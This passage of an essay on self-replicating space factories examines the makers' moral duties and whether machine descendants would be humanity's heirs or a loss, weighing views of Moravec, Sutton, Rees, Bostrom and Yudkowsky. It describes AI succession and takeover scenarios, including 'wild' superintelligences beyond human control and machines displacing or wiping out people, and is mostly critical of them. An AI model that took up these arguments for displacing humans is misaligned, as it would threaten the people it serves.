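A fair judge would use a standard that could clear the makers, consider what they could have known at the time, and hold people responsible only for what they had done. Almost every charge on the machines' behalf would depend on whether the machines could suffer, because abandoning factories that felt nothing would be no worse than littering.

If one in a thousand of the 3 billion factories that could fill the Moon could suffer, there would be 3 million possible victims. The harm is harder to count if the machines are copies. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if one being splits into five nearly identical ones and one of them dies ten minutes later, the loss seems smaller than the death of a unique being. That would not excuse letting all the copies suffer, and copies that had lived apart for centuries would no longer be nearly identical.

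The most serious charge would be abandonment. If the makers created minds that depended on parts and maintenance from Earth, then stopped the deliveries to save money, they would have behaved much like the couple with the boat. They would have a far better excuse if a war had destroyed the launch sites.

The judge might also accuse people of keeping slaves. NASA's team raised this in 1980, quoting the British minister Peter Walker on the chance to create "Athens without the slaves". The team asked whether intelligent, sensitive robots would be slaves, and pointed out that modern law, unlike Roman law, does not let parents enslave their children. It also asked whether machines more sensitive than people should have rights superior to ours. Emancipating the machines, as the team suggested, would answer the charge of slavery. But freeing a machine on a distant asteroid could amount to abandoning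 it, unless its makers first made sure it could manage by itself.

If the machines had feelings, a cap on replication would amount to forced sterilisation, and a dormant virus designed to wreck their neural networks would give somebody else the power to kill them. The makers could reply that they were protecting everyone else from a lineage that might overrun them. That is a reasonable defence of the cap, but a weaker defence of the virus if a gentler safeguard would have worked. Makers who left out the safeguards would instead be accused of recklessness. Makers could avoid much of the problem by following Schwitzgebel and Garza's advice not to build AIs whose moral status is unclear, but a lineage might still become able to suffer after its makers had lost control of it.

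Intelligent inhabitants of other solar systems could also bring charges. NASA's team asked whether such inhabitants own their sun, planets and asteroids, and whether a self-replicating machine may enter another solar system and use its material. If the machines had taken what belonged to someone else, people would share the blame for sending them, but any machine that understood what it was doing would also be to blame.

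If the machines returned after 2,000 years, the people they found on Earth would not be the ones who had sent the seed factory or cut off its supplies, so a fair judge could not punish them for those acts. If they were still living on wealth that the machines had produced, the judge could ask them to return some of it. The judge could also blame them for anything they did to the machines after the landing.

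## Whether machine descendants would be heirs or a loss

By the time the machines came back, people might have died out, or they might still live on one planet while machines lived around thousands of stars. Either would be a case of succession, the replacement of humans by machines as the beings that chiefly shape the future. Most writers on self-replicating machines have dreaded it. Freitas and Merkle cite authors from every decade between the 1910s and the 2000s who feared that such machines would get out of control or even displace all biological life, and only two works that were more hopeful. The hopeful writers nevertheless have a serious argument, with three premises and a conclusion:

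1. What matters most about humanity does not depend on human biology.
2. Machines can carry it.
3. Machines are better suited to space than people are, and will outgrow them.
4. So a future led by machine descendants can be a success.

Moravec accepts the whole argument. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, relies mainly on the third premise. The British astrophysicist Martin Rees also accepts the third, but whether he would welcome the machines depends on the second.

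The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because "can" is compatible with some machine futures being worthless. The third premise doesn't show that a machine future would be valuable either. If that premise is true, the machines' future will probably be much larger than ours, which makes it more important whether the first two premises hold.

### What the machines would inherit

Moravec bases the first two premises on heredity. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, he counts about a billion bits of information in human DNA, the product of at least three billion years of evolution. *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes a second inheritance, which people pass on by example, language, books and lately machines. It already holds far more information than their genes and changes much faster. Once robots are fully intelligent, this cultural inheritance could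 continue without human bodies. Moravec expects such robots to learn our skills and share our goals, so he calls them the children of our minds. The publisher's summary of his later book *Robot* (1999) adds that we will want our children to outdistance us.

The amount of information is a poor measure of what matters, though. NASA's seed factory needed 272 times as many bits of memory as Moravec counts in human DNA, but nearly all of that memory would have been used for information about mining, chemistry and machinery. It could instead have held about 34,000 books of a million characters each. The makers could send a separate library, but selection would do nothing to preserve it.

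Moravec's robots would pick up human goals by working among people, while the machines in the return scenario would spend that time away from people. Sutton's machines would inherit less from the start. In his abstract for *The future of AI*, he expects AI to move from learning from human data to learning from its own experience, which he thinks will make it much more powerful. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that large language models are about mimicking people. But mimicry is one way to inherit a culture, and a machine that learned everything from an asteroid might be brilliant yet inherit little from humanity beyond its first design.

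### Whether the machines would be conscious

A machine could store all of human culture without feeling anything, just as a library does. If joy, pain and love matter only because somebody experiences them, the second premise is false unless machines can be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough to have a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer does not make anyone wet.

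Moravec replies in *The Universal Robot* with an imagined operation. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The surgeon adjusts the program until its signals match those of the living tissue, lets it take over, and removes the layer. It repeats this layer by layer until a computer does everything that the brain did. The patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought.

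In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument. If experience faded during a replacement of this kind, the patient would go on reporting vivid colours and pains while feeling less and less, even though the patient's reasoning was sound. Chalmers found this hard to believe. His argument gives a good reason to expect that a close enough copy of a brain would be conscious, though a follower of Searle can insist that experience would fade in exactly this way.

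The argument that a copied brain would be conscious gives almost no reason to expect consciousness in a factory, since a lineage of mining machines never copies a brain. Moravec offers a different argument for robots in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, an undated conversation from the early 1990s. A robot that serves people has to predict their feelings. If it used the same methods on its own behaviour, it would describe itself as loving or afraid, and Moravec thinks this mixture of self-description and action comes very close to human consciousness. Abandoned factories might develop something similar by predicting one another's behaviour. But a machine could describe itself as afraid without feeling fear, and nobody has a test that would show whether it felt any.

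Rees's view of machine descendants depends on whether they would be conscious. In his 2018 book *On the Future*, as Centauri Dreams reports, he speculates that the pressures of space could end Darwinian evolution, with successive generations of machines directing the improvement of intelligence instead. He would find the future bleak if these machines were what philosophers call zombies, beings that behave as if they were conscious but feel nothing, but if they were conscious, he sees no reason why people should not welcome their dominance.

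Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that even conscious machines might not stay conscious. His scenario begins with human minds running as software in a competitive economy. Such a mind might save time by handing its arithmetic to a specialised program, and later its planning, memory and conversation, because minds that do so outcompete those that do not. In the end the economy may consist of efficient programs trading, none of them conscious. It could contain immense wealth and intelligence with nobody there to enjoy them, which Bostrom later called a Disneyland without children. In a milder version, conscious minds survive, but love, humour, games and art disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

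In a blog post responding to this "p-zombie apocalypse", Bayesian Investor (2017) complains that people sometimes seem to use the worry as an excuse to oppose one particular future. The worry requires competition to continue for a very long time with no single power able to restrain it. It also requires unconscious minds to need fewer resources than conscious ones for the same work, and nobody knows whether they would. Evolution apparently produced conscious animals while selecting only for survival, so consciousness may come with some useful way of processing information, in which case efficient machines might keep it.

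Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging whether machine descendants would enjoy their lives by imagining how we would feel if we worked constantly and never saw our families. A mind that differed from ours might love the work. This possibility makes a future of constant work less obviously grim, but only if the machines have minds.

### How easily human values could be lost

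The machines could be conscious and still want the wrong things. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile* argues that human values have many parts and that losing one of them can ruin the result. His best example is boredom. A mind with nearly all of our values but no wish for variety might find the single best experience available and repeat it indefinitely. He claims that several different losses would be fatal, but not that every loss would be.

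Whether machine descendants would be heirs or a loss depends largely on how the parts of human values combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each with a 90 percent chance of surviving in a lineage. If their values add up, the machines keep 90 percent of what matters on average, which would be a fairly good inheritance. If losing any one part ruins everything, and the parts survive independently, the chance of keeping anything of value is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Human values probably include parts of both kinds. A future without music would be poorer but still worth having, while a future without variety, or without anyone who feels anything, might be worth nothing.

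Yudkowsky would be satisfied with machine descendants that kept the right values, but he doubts that people will get them by default. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their argument concerns AI built on Earth, but doubts about whether the right values will be passed on apply even more to machines that change for centuries without supervision.

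Hanson has replied in several essays on AI risk that our biological descendants would become strange to us too. A farmer of a thousand years ago would be appalled by much of what people now believe about religion, family and authority, and there is no reason to think values will stop changing. People who would accept their own distant descendants despite such differences therefore cannot consistently condemn machines just for having different values.

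This is a good answer to anyone who wants the future to keep present-day values exactly, but it is less effective against Yudkowsky. The farmer and his descendants share many things that neither would think to mention, such as getting bored, loving their children and disliking pain. Human generations also overlap, so the old can argue with the young for decades. At 25 years per generation, 2,000 years of human descent contain 80 generations. Factories that copied themselves every year would go through 80 generations in 80 years, with no elders to argue with. If each generation changed as much in both cases, the machines would become strange to us 25 times faster than our human descendants would.

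Machine descendants may seem strange partly because of people's own attitudes. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) considers machine intellects as "descendants" that could begin humanity's expansion beyond the solar system, and sees people's difficulty in identifying with them as a cultural obstacle. Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* expects "human" to mean "biological human" to most people until about the end of the century, after which the felt difference may disappear. People's feelings are weak evidence of whether such machines would be heirs or a loss, because people could grow fond of machines that had lost everything worth passing on, or recoil from machines that had kept it.

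### From outgrowing people to replacing them

The third premise is easiest to support in the case of space. Rees points out that machines would not need an atmosphere and might even prefer weightlessness, which makes it easier to build large, light structures. NASA's team recommended machines without crews for early missions because life support is so expensive. But being better suited to space has no bearing on whether machines would be worthy heirs, just as a bacterial spore is not a worthy heir because it survives in a vacuum better than a person does.

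It is less certain that machines will become more intelligent than people, although the evidence has moved in Moravec's favour. In 1991 he expected robots with reptile-like abilities between 2000 and 2010 and human-like reasoning in the 2030s. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he put the reptile stage at perhaps 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners arrived roughly as he described them, but the general-purpose household robot did not. Software has done better than robots. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern writes of Moravec's "vindication" and notes that he has been publicly silent for almost two decades, though he agreed to an interview with a journalist in April 2026.

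Crude comparisons of computing speed deserve less trust, because estimates of the brain's speed vary widely and a faster processor does not make a mind wiser. In 1980 NASA's team estimated that microprocessors handle data at least a million times faster per kilogram than the brain. Moravec estimated in 2000 that imitating a 1.5-kilogram brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. If an instruction counts as roughly one bit, his figure reduces the NASA team's minimum ratio from a million to about 150.

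Sutton bases his case on power rather than hardware. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he made four claims in September 2025: there is no global consensus on how the world should be run, people will eventually create true intelligence, that intelligence will surpass human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. He concludes that AI is the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he urged people at a conference in Edmonton to meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

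The four claims make a fair case that succession will be hard to prevent. The last is the most doubtful, since armies and large organisations have often beaten cleverer opponents, but it becomes convincing when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees. None of the four gives people a reason to be proud of succession, because an inevitable outcome can still be worth resisting, as when doctors try to postpone death. To show that succession would be good, Sutton also needs the first two premises.

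### The claims of people who are alive

Even if the machines' future would be wonderful, they would have no right to kill or dispossess living people to start it sooner, just as grown children may not throw their parents out of a house because they would make better use of it. This objection concerns how the machines come to power, not their value.

Moravec offers several answers to this problem. In the interview with Blair, he proposes taxing robot-run companies and lowering the retirement age until it reaches birth, so that everyone lives on a pension. In *The Universal Robot*, industry moves into space and supports the Earth as a nature preserve. By 2000 he was distinguishing "tame" superintelligences, which would protect people "for a while", from "wild" ones beyond human constraints. He thought the future belonged to the wild ones, and that people should give the machines every advantage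 and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

None of these arrangements would bind the wild machines. In a book excerpt printed with the interview, Moravec describes an expanding machine intelligence that consumes whatever it meets, including whole alien biospheres, and recreates the inhabitants as simulations that do not know anything has happened. He regards them as more secure than before. But the intelligence does not ask for their consent, and if the simulations are not conscious, it has killed all the inhabitants.

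According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that people who treat powerful AI systems as slaves would be acting unethically, and that the systems might eventually assert their place as our "successors". If the systems have minds, he has a point about confining them. But declining to build them wrongs no one, because a mind that never exists can't be wronged. Drawing on his first claim, Sutton would answer that no one can decline on behalf of the whole world. That makes refusal difficult, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help build them.

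He would rather have "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. This protects people as long as they have something to offer the machines. Horses worked beside people for thousands of years and lost most of their jobs within a few decades of the first cheap cars and tractors.

The objection is weaker if people become the successors. In Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), Sutton's aim is to understand intelligence well enough "to create (or become)" more intelligent beings. The idea has spread beyond the laboratories. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, opens with a Silicon Valley host who, by one guest's account, told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically. People who volunteered for such a change would have no complaint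 about displacement, but those who declined it still would.

### Waystation or dead end

In 1980, NASA's team argued that in the very long term, humanity is either a biological "waystation" in the evolution of the universe or an evolutionary dead end. If people stay on Earth, the team wrote, a natural disaster or their own folly will almost certainly wipe them out, perhaps within centuries or millennia. If they survive, their civilization may stagnate for lack of a frontier. The team thought people could avoid a dead end by sending self-replicating machines into the cosmos as their "offspring", or by living inside vast habitats that copy themselves whenever they fill up.

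People who spread through the galaxy in habitats, the second way out, would be neither a dead end nor a stage on the way to something else. They might also change gradually, with no moment at which one kind of being gave way to another. According to Bostrom, transhumanists see human nature as a work in progress that people can learn to remould. Humanity could also be both a stage and a dead end, if a lineage of machines replaced it and then wore out like Kowald's probes, leaving nothing. *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, an old newsgroup post, describes extermination followed by the rapid extinction of the machines as particularly worrisome.

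Humanity need not die out if it produces machine descendants. All land animals with backbones descend from fish, and there are still plenty of fish. Calling humanity a "waystation" also implies that evolution has a destination, but selection does not give it one.

A species that stays on one planet is in real danger, and spreading out would help. If a settled world has a 1 percent chance of destruction each century, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 37 percent. With ten such worlds, each able to survive alone, the chance that at least one lasts that long is about 99 percent, provided that the disasters are independent. Asteroid impacts would meet that condition, but a war or a hostile machine lineage that travelled between the worlds would not. The calculation is the same whether people or machines live on the worlds, so it is a reason to settle space but not a reason for machines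 to replace people.

The team listed four outcomes for a universe shared with self-replicating machines: we dominate them, they dominate us, we coexist as separate species, or we form a symbiosis. It found symbiosis the most exciting because humanity might become immortal, though only as part of a larger system.

All four outcomes describe relations between two surviving parties, so they leave out most of the ways in which things could go badly. People might survive without the machines, the machines without people, or neither. The team knew that the machines might outlast people. It quoted the physicist J. P. Wesley's 1974 prediction that machines would make carbon-based life extinct, but it called such views unduly pessimistic. It also quoted Burhoe, a professor of theology and the sciences in Chicago, who asked whether people would become the "household pets" of the new kingdom of life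 or die out like the other human species. The word "dominate" would have to be stretched for one outcome to cover both people kept as pets and their extinction.

Domination is also hard to recognise. The team repeated a joke about an alien biologist in Los Angeles who concludes that the car is the dominant form of life and that human beings are its detachable brains and reproductive organs. Drivers believe they are in charge, and they usually are. The outcomes can also occur together. In Moravec's picture, people run the Earth, machines run everything else, and the people depend on the machines for their income.

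The team's own example shows a weakness in symbiosis. Many flowering plants need insects to carry their pollen, and the partnership lasts because neither side can easily do the other's job. Machines need people to build them now. Once they can copy themselves, a habitat with a human crew has to use material and energy for air, water and food that a habitat without a crew can use for growth. In open competition, the crews would tend to disappear. The partnership could last if the machines valued their passengers or if some authority protected them, but it would then depend on values rather than mutual need.

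### Two lineages from one seed

A single seed factory could have two lineages of descendants, each spread over a million asteroids. One lineage is curious and caring. It studies whatever it finds, keeps the library its makers sent, and makes an effort not to harm other beings. The other only turns rock into copies of itself. Most people would call the first an heir and the second a loss, but several of the views above cannot explain why.

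| What a view counts | Curious and caring lineage | Copying lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Descent from humanity | Heir | Heir |
| Spread of organised matter | Success | Success, perhaps a larger one |
| Intelligence | Depends on how intelligent it is | Depends on how intelligent it is |
| Conscious experience | Unknown | Unknown |
| Inherited human values | Probably an heir | Loss |
| Treatment of living people | Depends on what it did to them | Depends on what it did to them |

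Moravec's description of machines as our children doesn't distinguish the two lineages if it refers only to descent, because both have the same parents. His account of cultural inheritance works better, since only the first lineage keeps more than the engineering. NASA's team imagined self-replicating machines setting off "a chain reaction of organization" that would spread the rules of life across the universe, and the copying lineage would do that very well.

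Sutton's argument from power does not distinguish between the two if they are equally intelligent, but he also told Patel that the universe is moving from an age of replicators to an age of designed things. By that measure, a lineage that only copies itself has returned to the age of replicators.

The answer based on consciousness is the most awkward, because an observer would see curiosity and care only as patterns of behaviour. The first lineage might protect every creature it met and feel nothing, while the second might consist of billions of suffering miners. Anyone who thinks only experience matters would then have to call the first lineage empty and the second a catastrophe, but could not tell by watching whether either lineage felt anything.

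Yudkowsky's view distinguishes the lineages most easily, but it does not guarantee that the first is a success, because curiosity and care are only two parts of human value and the missing parts might matter. Hanson's reply is a useful warning against condemning the first lineage just because its curiosity takes forms we would find dull or repulsive.

In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella interviews Sutton for a series of interviews with AI researchers about how people should define and create a "worthy successor". The makers of a self-replicating seed factory would need an answer before launch, because selection would tend to favour descendants that made more copies of themselves by giving up curiosity and care.
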